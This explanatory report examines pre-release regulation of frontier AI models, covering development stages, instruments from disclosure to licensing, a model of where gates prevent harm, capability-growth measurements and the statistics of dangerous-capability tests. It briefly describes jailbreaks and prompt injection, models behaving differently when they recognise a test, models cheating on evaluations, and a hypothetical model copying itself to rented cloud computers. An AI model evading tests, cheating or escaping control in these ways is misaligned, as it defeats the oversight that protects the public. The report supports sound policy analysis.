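# Pre-deployment testing rules for dangerous AI models, and where in development regulation can act

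## What does it mean to regulate an AI model before it is released?

Regulating an AI model before release means setting rules that a developer must follow before it lets outsiders use the model. The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, because some of them can now do things that could cause large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software. Governments already require the makers of medicines and aircraft to prove in advance that their products are safe, but leave most software alone until something goes wrong. The case for treating frontier models like medicines depends on whether anyone with the power to act can detect a dangerous capability early enough.

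Release comes at the end of a process that takes many months, and a regulator could step in at several points along the way.

### From chips to release

The process starts with hardware. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers own their chips and others rent them from cloud companies. Even before the model exists, the chip seller or cloud company knows who the customer is and roughly how much computing power the customer has bought. This is the only stage before release at which outsiders learn much without the developer's help.

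In pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images and other material through the model, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until it predicts such material well. The result is a base model, which is in effect a very large file on servers that the developer owns or rents. Further training, called post-training, makes the base model useful. The developer rewards good answers, penalises bad ones, tests the result and trains again, saving copies called snapshots along the way. Outsiders see almost none of this unless the developer gives them access.

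Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, shows how the later stages run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, gives dates for most of the steps. Early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable, so the company held a 24-hour internal review, its first of that kind, to make sure the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. On 24 February 2026 it opened an early version to its staff. In this stage, called internal deployment, the model does real work inside the company, the weights stay where they were, and outsiders rely on what the developer chooses to tell them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internally deployed systems as an area where policymakers and the public know especially little.

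Anthropic published the card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. By then its tests had shown that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outside groups, including government organisations, had also tested the model. Anthropic decided against general release and gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only. Under an arrangement like this, partners normally send requests to the model on the developer's servers. They learn a good deal about what the model can do, within the terms they have signed, but do not receive a copy of it.

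Anthropic did release a later model to the public, in June 2026. It offered Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and reserved Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a few trusted partners. The difference between a model (the set of weights) and a system (the model together with the filters, tools and interface around it) matters for drafting any rule. A test of Fable 5 with its filters on measures the system and could miss most of what the underlying model can do.

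Anthropic's models are hosted, meaning users reach them through servers the company controls. The company can watch for misuse, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes open weights gives up this control, because anyone can download the weights, run them and study them as closely as they like, and nobody can recall them.

Models also change after release. Developers retrain them and connect them to new tools. Customers train them further on their own data (fine-tuning) or build software around them that lets the models plan and act over many steps (scaffolding). The developer of a hosted model can see some of these changes, but when the weights are open, people can make them on their own machines, where the developer can't see them. David Janků's essay *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites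 studies in which researchers removed a model's safety training with a handful of examples, for as little as 200 dollars.

### Dangerous capabilities, and how developers look for them

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm. In cybersecurity, one example is Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting unknown software flaws. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use such a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses a different scale. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open new routes.

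The definition of a dangerous capability should take into account the risks that exist without the model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. A chatbot that only repeats information available in any library adds little risk.

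An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic used several kinds to assess biological risk. Specialists probed the model and compared its help with that of human experts, biologists with doctorates tried to work out dangerous scenarios with its assistance, and automated tests checked its knowledge and laboratory planning. The company measured the model's help against what people could have achieved with the tools available in 2023.

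A model's test score depends heavily on how much effort the tester puts into elicitation, the work of getting the model to show its full ability. Anthropic's testers used a "helpful-only" version of their model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They gave it search and research tools, rewrote their prompts after studying its failures, let it reason at length in most tests, and reported the highest automated score that any snapshot of the model reached. Without such effort, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out.

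Safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and restrictions on who has access, limit what users can get from a model. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed the CB-1 threshold, and applied strong real-time filters regardless. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model. A rule that takes effect only once a test has proved danger would not have applied in either case. Legislators therefore have to decide who bears the burden of an inconclusive result, and they largely do so when they choose a regulatory instrument.

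### Five instruments, from disclosure to licence

The table lists the main legal instruments in order of how much control they give an authority, each in its usual form.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety policies, and sometimes test results and serious incidents | Penalise false or missing statements |
| Notification | Tell the authority that a model is in training or close to release | Ask questions and prepare |
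| Duty to test | Evaluate the model before release, alone or with an outside tester, and report the findings | Penalise a company that skips or falsifies the tests |
| Approval rule | Wait for permission before it releases a model | Withhold permission or attach conditions |
| Developer licence | Hold a licence in order to build frontier models at all, and keep to its terms | Refuse, suspend or revoke the licence |

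American state laws so far fall near the top of the table. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The rules in the bottom two rows have precedents in other industries. Anderljung and colleagues, who use the terms "deployment" and "development" licences, compare the approval rule to the law on medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing. For control during development, they cite experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone flies them, and the American programme for dangerous pathogens, under which most people who merely possess a listed agent must register, pass security assessments and submit to inspections. The table's ranking is imperfect, because a licence that every applicant gets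 constrains a company less than a demanding duty to test.

A duty to test a model differs from a rule that requires approval before release. A developer fulfils a duty to test by running the tests and reporting the results, even if they are alarming. To stop the release, a regulator also needs a legal standard for what is too dangerous, the authority to decide that a model fails it, and the power to issue an order that the company must obey. Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model at length and then held it back, though it notes that even its own safety policy did not require it to do so. A law that required only testing and reporting would have allowed Anthropic to release the model after the same tests.

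Drafters in Washington have treated the power to require tests separately from the power to block a release. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying Politico's reporting, describes a draft bill that Anthropic was pitching to members of Congress in October 2026. The bill would require developers to test their frontier models and submit to independent evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to halt the model, so a bad test result would not block a release by itself. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than a billion dollars in damage, or kill or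 seriously injure more than 50 people. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a separate Senate draft that would also add a power to block models. Congress had enacted neither by mid-October.

### History, 2023 to 2024

The first proposals were stronger than most of what legislators have since passed. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for AI, collects several from 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate that his company supported licensing with risk assessments before deployment, Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND called for a licensing regime, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that made licences conditional on testing before release. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went less far, requiring only that developers of the largest models notify the government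 and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to follow written safety plans and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have made the initial judgement of that risk themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without regard to where people used them.

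### Why act before release at all?

Much of the later debate builds on an argument by Anderljung and colleagues. The group came from universities and think tanks but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some of them helped argue for rules that would bind their own employers. Being named on the paper did not mean agreeing with every claim in it. The paper describes three problems that set frontier models apart from ordinary software.

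AI models can gain capabilities unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can improve suddenly. The examples in 2023 were harmless, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, and researchers disputed how real the jumps were. More recently, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard hacking contest, in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A regulator's knowledge of what AI models can do can therefore go out of date within months, although these scores come from two different models, the second specialised for programming, and so are not evidence of a sudden jump in a single model.

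If nobody can infer a model's abilities from those of its predecessor, someone has to test each new model before its release. But the same unpredictability makes the tests less reliable. Anderljung and colleagues concede that there are far too many possible tasks to check and that users keep discovering abilities that developers missed. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some discoveries come only after a million people have the model. Unpredictability is therefore as strong a reason to test models again after release as it is to test them before.

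Deployed models are also hard to make safe. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users can get around the refusals, and attackers can hide instructions in an email or web page that the model then follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such attacks have become more difficult, but that users can still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Developers cannot simply remove every risky skill, because a model that can find software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Since safeguards may fail after release, someone should examine them, and the capabilities behind them, while it is still possible to hold the model back.

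Anderljung and colleagues propose matching restrictions to a model's assessed risk. A model with no severe risk would face no extra restrictions. If the assessment is inconclusive, the developer would limit who receives the weights and watch for new evidence, perhaps for twelve months. A model with some severe risks but also safe uses would be released with strong safeguards, including identity checks on customers. The developer would withhold a model only if it could not reduce the model's severe risks with enough confidence.

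The last problem is that models spread. They are very expensive to build but cheap to run, so far more people could misuse a dangerous model than could create one. Competitors also catch up, and the paper puts the gap between OpenAI's GPT-3 and a better model at DeepMind at about seven months. Developers can shorten the gap further through distillation, training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, even when the stronger one's weights are secret. The argument for acting before release is simplest for open-weight models, because regulators cannot retrieve the copies afterward.

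Theft and leaks are reasons to regulate even earlier in development. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the files on several websites. Meta had not released the model to the public, so a rule that applied only at general release would have come too late. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest that developers might need a licence to develop a model as well as approval to release it, with security requirements that apply before a training run begins. They reserve both kinds of licensing for the highest-risk activities, where the evidence points to large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and they warn that licensing the models of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the danger. Janků, writing for CFG, goes further and wants governments to decide which systems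 are too risky to build. Those decisions would have to rest on forecasts, because there is no model to test before training.

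## What decides how much a rule can achieve at a given stage?

A rule that applies before training takes effect before nearly all of the possible harm could occur, but regulators can rely only on forecasts. After release, they know far more about the model but may no longer be able to control it. A simple measure makes it easier to compare these two stages with those in between.

### A measure with three factors

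Call any point at which a rule lets someone stop a model or restrict its use a gate. The share of a dangerous model's expected harm that a gate prevents is roughly a × d × c, where

- a is the share of the expected harm that is still ahead when the model reaches the gate,
- d is the chance that someone with the power to act detects the danger there, and
- c is the chance that detection leads to an effective restriction.

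Expected harm means each possible harm weighted by its probability. This report uses it as a simplified measure for comparing stages. It doesn't come from a law or a study, and the numbers in the table are fictional.

| Gate | a | d | c | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of internal use | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.285 |
| Release | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.392 |
| After open-weight release | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.027 |

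When internal use starts, almost all of the harm is still ahead, except for a little that could arise during training, for instance if thieves took the weights. The example assumes that testers have had less time with the model than they will by release, and that outsiders find it harder to restrict what a company does on its own servers than to stop a launch. After an open-weight release, users will probably discover the danger, but nobody can recall the copies. Because the factors multiply, excellent detection can't make up for a c close to zero.

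The release gate prevents the most harm here, but only because 70% of the harm is still ahead at release. Suppose more of the harm arises inside the company, perhaps because the model attacks outside systems while working for its developer, or helps to build a more dangerous successor. If only 30% of the harm is still ahead at release, the release gate prevents 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168 of it. The internal-use gate still prevents 0.285, which is now more than the release gate. (The value of a after release would also have to fall below 0.3.) If the other numbers stay the same, the two gates prevent equal amounts when about 51% of the harm is still ahead at release.

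Some evidence suggests that internal use is becoming more important. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from interviews and informal polls and could be much too high. Higher productivity is also not a harm in itself, but a release gate would not have affected any of this work.

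### What the product leaves out

The measure d does not count false alarms. A regulator that blocked every model would have a d of 1, because it would never miss a dangerous one. Suppose that 5 models in 100 are dangerous, and that a test catches 4 of them but also flags 10 of the 95 harmless ones. Then d is 0.8, even though 10 of the 14 models the regulator holds back are harmless.

The measure also leaves out the drawbacks of a gate. Holding a model back delays its benefits, some of which are protective, as with the partners who used Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. A gate that prevents slightly less harm may be the better choice if it is much cheaper or delays fewer harmless models. The measure also assumes that small and large harms are equally likely to be detected. If the worst dangers are the hardest to find, a gate with a high d could still miss most of the expected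 harm.

Finally, the shares of harm that different gates prevent cannot simply be added together. In the first example, internal use and release together seem to prevent 0.285 + 0.392 = 0.677 of the harm, but this counts twice the cases in which either gate would have been enough. If the gates fail independently, the correct total is about 0.56. But gates often share weaknesses. For example, the same company may supply the access for both reviews, and testers may use the same tests. If the internal-use gate would also have missed every danger that the release gate misses, the total drops to about 0.47, and the internal-use gate adds little beyond the harm it prevents before release. A second review is therefore most useful when it uses different tests, people and sources of information.

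### Acting in time

A testing rule works only if there is time to test the model, decide and act before it causes serious harm or spreads irreversibly. If a model's weights leak onto the internet, for example, the deadline is when so many people have copies that no authority could find them all.

Testing alone can use up the available time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an evaluation of about 1,000 test runs should in theory take a day but in practice takes at least one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check whether the model succeeded by cheating. A regulator that began such an evaluation on the day Meta shared LLaMA with researchers would probably have finished after the weights leaked.

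Under the draft bill that Anthropic was pitching, a decision would take up to 72 more hours for the evaluator's report, plus the time needed to persuade a judge. That delay is acceptable if the model is waiting for release, but it may not be if the company is already using it internally.

Whether a government can act quickly depends largely on what it has prepared. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, suggest imagining that an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. If that happened today, who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would it need to shut the computers down? The researchers rated how well 13 types of government response would work in a range of AI crises. In the large majority of cases, they judged that a government could use the response in time only if it had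 prepared it beforehand. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, and the lack of any one would have made the whole response fail. The pilot is very small, covering 13 of 65 responses with no more than two ratings for each, and the researchers treat the results as tentative. The main finding is still plausible, because an agency can't draft a shutdown power during the emergency in which it needs one.

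The time available for safety checks may also be shrinking. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when a model helps build its successor, the successor arrives sooner and does even more of the work on the one after that. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Each generation leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it starts work on the next. This affects internal use first, because a company can use a model to develop the next one without releasing it.

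### How much changes during a review

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast capabilities grow. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Task length here means human working time, and a model with a two-hour horizon typically finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person.

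If the horizon doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) over a review of T days. The table compares doubling times of four months (122 days) and about seven months (196 days).

| Length of review | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 60 days | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
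| 180 days | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| One year | 8 times | 3.6 times |

These factors describe the leading models as a group. The model under review need not change, so its test results do not become 20% wrong over a 30-day review. The growth matters because the developer keeps working on other models during the review, and because a threshold or test that suited last year's models may not suit the next ones.

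The seven-month figure comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that horizons had doubled at about that rate since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. A few months later, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster rate at one doubling every four months. When METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with a larger set of tasks, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, so the four-month figure describes only recent growth. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the best horizon rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. That is a doubling about every 4.4 months or slightly faster, which fits the four-month figure.

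Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

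The four-month figure is only a rough guide. The original tasks are mostly about software, have clear instructions and can be marked automatically. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that many of them are so unrealistic, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the benchmark shows almost nothing about AI's wider effects. The newest models are also hard to measure. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

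Much of this criticism concerns the length of the horizon more than its rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error largely cancels out of the growth rate if it is the same proportion at every task length, but not if it grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could cause an error of the second kind.

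Data from real work are mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on research tasks inside the company rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. But Ramez Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at an 80% success rate, task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

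The relevant success rate depends on the danger. An attacker who can try a hundred times to break into a network may find a model useful even if it usually fails. For a task that allows only one attempt, the slower growth at high reliability is the better guide. The four-month figure is a reasonable planning assumption for cyber capabilities, but it is close to a guess for biological weapons because neither series measures biological risk.

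Growth may also have sped up. METR, working at Anthropic, estimated that the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate uses an index of benchmark scores instead of task length. If task length followed the same pattern, a doubling time of four months would shrink to about two, and task length would roughly double during a 60-day review. The finding may not hold for the whole industry. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on an AI news site, reports that METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers.

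### Safety margins

A rule's threshold is the level of capability at which a duty begins. It has to be lower than the level at which models become dangerous, because otherwise the regulator would usually act too late. The difference between the two levels is the safety margin. It must cover how much capabilities can grow before a restriction takes effect, how far measurements may underestimate them, and how much users can add afterwards with better tools or further training.

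Suppose a regulator believes that models become dangerous when they can carry out cyberattacks that would take an expert 200 hours. Developers test every 90 days, and it takes another 60 days to finish the tests, decide and act. In the worst case, a model passes just below the threshold, and 150 days go by before anyone can restrict its successor. If task length doubles every four months, it grows about 2.35 times in that period. If the measured horizon may also be 2.3 times too short, as in ErnestScribbler's analysis, the two factors multiply to about 5.4, so the threshold should be no higher than 200 ÷ 5.4, or about 37 hours. That figure makes no allowance for better tools, and it already exceeds the 16 hours up to which METR trusted its older tasks.

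Even this margin assumes smooth growth, but successive models can differ by more than the trend implies. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released just two months earlier. On trend, it would have been about 1.4 times as high. Noise may explain some of the gap, but a regulator setting a threshold can't count on that. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations, which would make a given margin more dependable.

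When a threshold lies inside the margin of error, it can be unclear whether a company has crossed it, as Anthropic's own policy shows. According to Rodriguez, the company has committed to stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's best estimate for October was a speed-up of about two times, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration, but the true speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The company could therefore have been well short of its threshold or well past it. A threshold of 1.3 times would have required it to strengthen its security while it was still unclear whether its research had doubled in speed.

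A wide margin brings more harmless models under the rule. In the fictional example, every model with a horizon between 37 and 200 hours would face duties meant for a danger it does not yet pose. Light duties, such as more frequent tests, therefore make sense at the lower level, with a ban on release reserved for models closer to the danger. The unit used to measure the margin also matters, because Bengio and colleagues observe that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. Models could therefore have reached the danger while a margin measured in computing power appeared unchanged.

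### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, industries and daily habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is the motor car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

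At an early gate, a is high and d is low, while at a late gate d is high and c is low. Each factor can change at a different speed, so the dilemma does not imply that the best gate is always in the middle. If the weights are open, c drops sharply within days of release. If the model is hosted, c declines slowly, as customers come to depend on the service and object when the developer withdraws it.

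Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to correct, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. For frontier models, his advice supports releasing a model in stages on the developer's own servers, where bad decisions are reversible. It is also an argument against publishing the weights of a model whose abilities are still uncertain, although researchers and smaller companies would then lose the benefits of open access.

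Another reply is to decide the response in advance. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer or government names a capability and says what it will do if a model reaches it, without having to predict when that will happen. Mengesha and colleagues want states to do the same, so that, long before a model crosses a threshold, they know who will act and with what authority. But someone still has to notice when a model crosses a threshold, and the thresholds that developers have published differ substantially. The researchers warn that disagreement over whether a model has crossed one can block any response, and that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint where nobody verifies or enforces it.

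A commitment also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. An influenza pandemic was the top risk on the UK's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues therefore favour responses that would help in many crises, such as mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries.

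The dilemma also looks different when one party knows more than another. Collingridge was mainly concerned with harms that nobody could foresee. The developer of a frontier model may know much about it months before regulators do, and regulators can raise d at an early gate by getting access to that knowledge. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that this can work. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, and METR reached conclusions that outsiders could not have drawn from public information.

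However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a regulator bound by confidentiality.

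METR has no power to restrict a model, so its access alone does not meet the definition of d, which requires that somebody with the power to act detects the danger. Anthropic has said that it will give six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that such arrangements are at the companies' discretion. A company can therefore withdraw access, including when the evidence becomes alarming.

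## How reliably do tests find dangerous capabilities?

Even a regulator with permanent access to a company's models will miss dangers that its tests can't reveal. Testers can often prove that a model can do something harmful, but proving that it can't is much harder. A rule that allows release after a clean test result depends on proof that the model lacks the harmful capability.

### From a threat to a verdict

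A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they already have and what the AI would add. A student trying to grow a virus alone needs different help than a criminal group that has already broken into a company's network. The choice of threat model matters because testers rarely find dangers they did not look for.

The testers then choose tasks that stand in for the threat. They can't let a model attack a real company, so they build an imitation of a company's network or write puzzles that need the same skills. This makes the test safe and easy to score, but less like a real attack.

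The next step is elicitation, in which METR connects the model to a scaffold and tries it out on a small set of practice tasks. Staff pick a scaffold that suits the model and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, with limits on time and on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

Scoring is simple if the task is to find a hidden file, because the model either finds it or doesn't. For a long task, testers may count how many steps the model completed. If the task is to write a plan, a person or another AI model has to judge how good it is, and both make mistakes.

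Finally, the testers compare the score with a threshold. This takes judgement, because tests produce percentages while companies mostly write their thresholds in words, such as "significantly help". In August 2026, Anthropic did not think it had reached its threshold for faster AI research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had reached it, after she read her colleagues' findings for October alongside the company's policy. The two-month difference may explain part of the disagreement, but a regulator would still have had to decide whose interpretation to accept.

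### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. One of its hardest tests is a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete 32 steps to take over the network, starting with finding out what is on it. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

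The three successful runs show that the model can carry out a long attack without human help, at least on a small, weakly protected network that it can already reach. They don't show that it could break into a well-defended one, because the simulated network had no staff defending it and lacked common security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI had also told the model to attack, so the runs don't show what it would do unprompted.

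Failures are harder to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves attacking the technology that runs industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial systems. By May, AISI had received a later snapshot of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this snapshot finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A regulator reassured by the April failure would have had to reconsider about a month later.

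If a developer gives testers an early checkpoint and then continues training, the public may receive a version that no outsider has examined. A testing law would have to specify which version the tests must cover and how much a model can change before the developer has to repeat the tests.

### How many runs are enough?

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, provided the testers check that it didn't cheat. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of tokens, refused because of its safety training, struggled with an unsuitable scaffold, been given a broken task or been unlucky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it than they would in real use.

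The effect of luck is the easiest of these to calculate. If a model succeeds in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)^n. Mythos Preview's first results suggest a p of about 0.3. Three runs would miss such a capability 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time, and ten runs 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3% of the time.

The same formula shows how much a series of failures rules out. If a model fails all ten runs, testers can calculate the true success rate r at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)^10 = 0.05 gives r of about 0.26, so testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 26%. For larger numbers of runs, this upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

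| Number of runs | Chance of missing a 30% capability | Chance of missing a 10% capability | Chance of missing a 1% capability | Upper bound on the true rate if every run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 73% | 97% | 63% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 90% | 26% |
| 30 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 74% | 10% |
| 100 | Practically zero | Under 0.01% | 37% | 3% |

If a model fails at a dangerous task in all ten test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with five attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time, so ten failed runs are weak evidence of safety against hackers. They are more reassuring when an attacker's first failure would use up scarce materials or alert the police.

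Small samples also make improvements hard to measure. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7% to 65%, and with 6 in 10 it runs from 26% to 88%. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints had been equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as AISI saw would have appeared about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement was real, but ten attempts are too few to tell how big it was.

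Testers also need many different tasks, because repeating one task doesn't show how a model will do on others. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest. A tester who had picked one of the tasks it never solved could have run it a hundred times without learning that the model could solve others.

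More runs also don't help if the test itself is flawed. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, which would show in 30% of runs. If the model fails ten runs, that chance drops to 0.7%. Now suppose there is also a one-in-four chance that the setup prevents the model from ever succeeding, perhaps because the token limit is too low. The chance of a dangerous capability is then still about 6.3% after ten failures and 5.9% after a hundred. After the first ten runs, the testers should spend their remaining time improving the setup.

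### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability testers measure in a model and the ability a determined user could bring out. Part of this gap appears only after release, as people find better ways to use the model.

A model that is safely below a capability threshold when it passes its tests can cross it later without anyone training a new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence of this. It examines ways to improve a finished model, including better prompts, tools, scaffolds, picking the best of several answers, and fine-tuning on new data. For each, it estimates how much more computing power the developer would have needed during training to get the same gain. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold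 one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper relies on published results rather than new experiments, and the models it covers are now several generations old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but finished models can still be improved in these ways.

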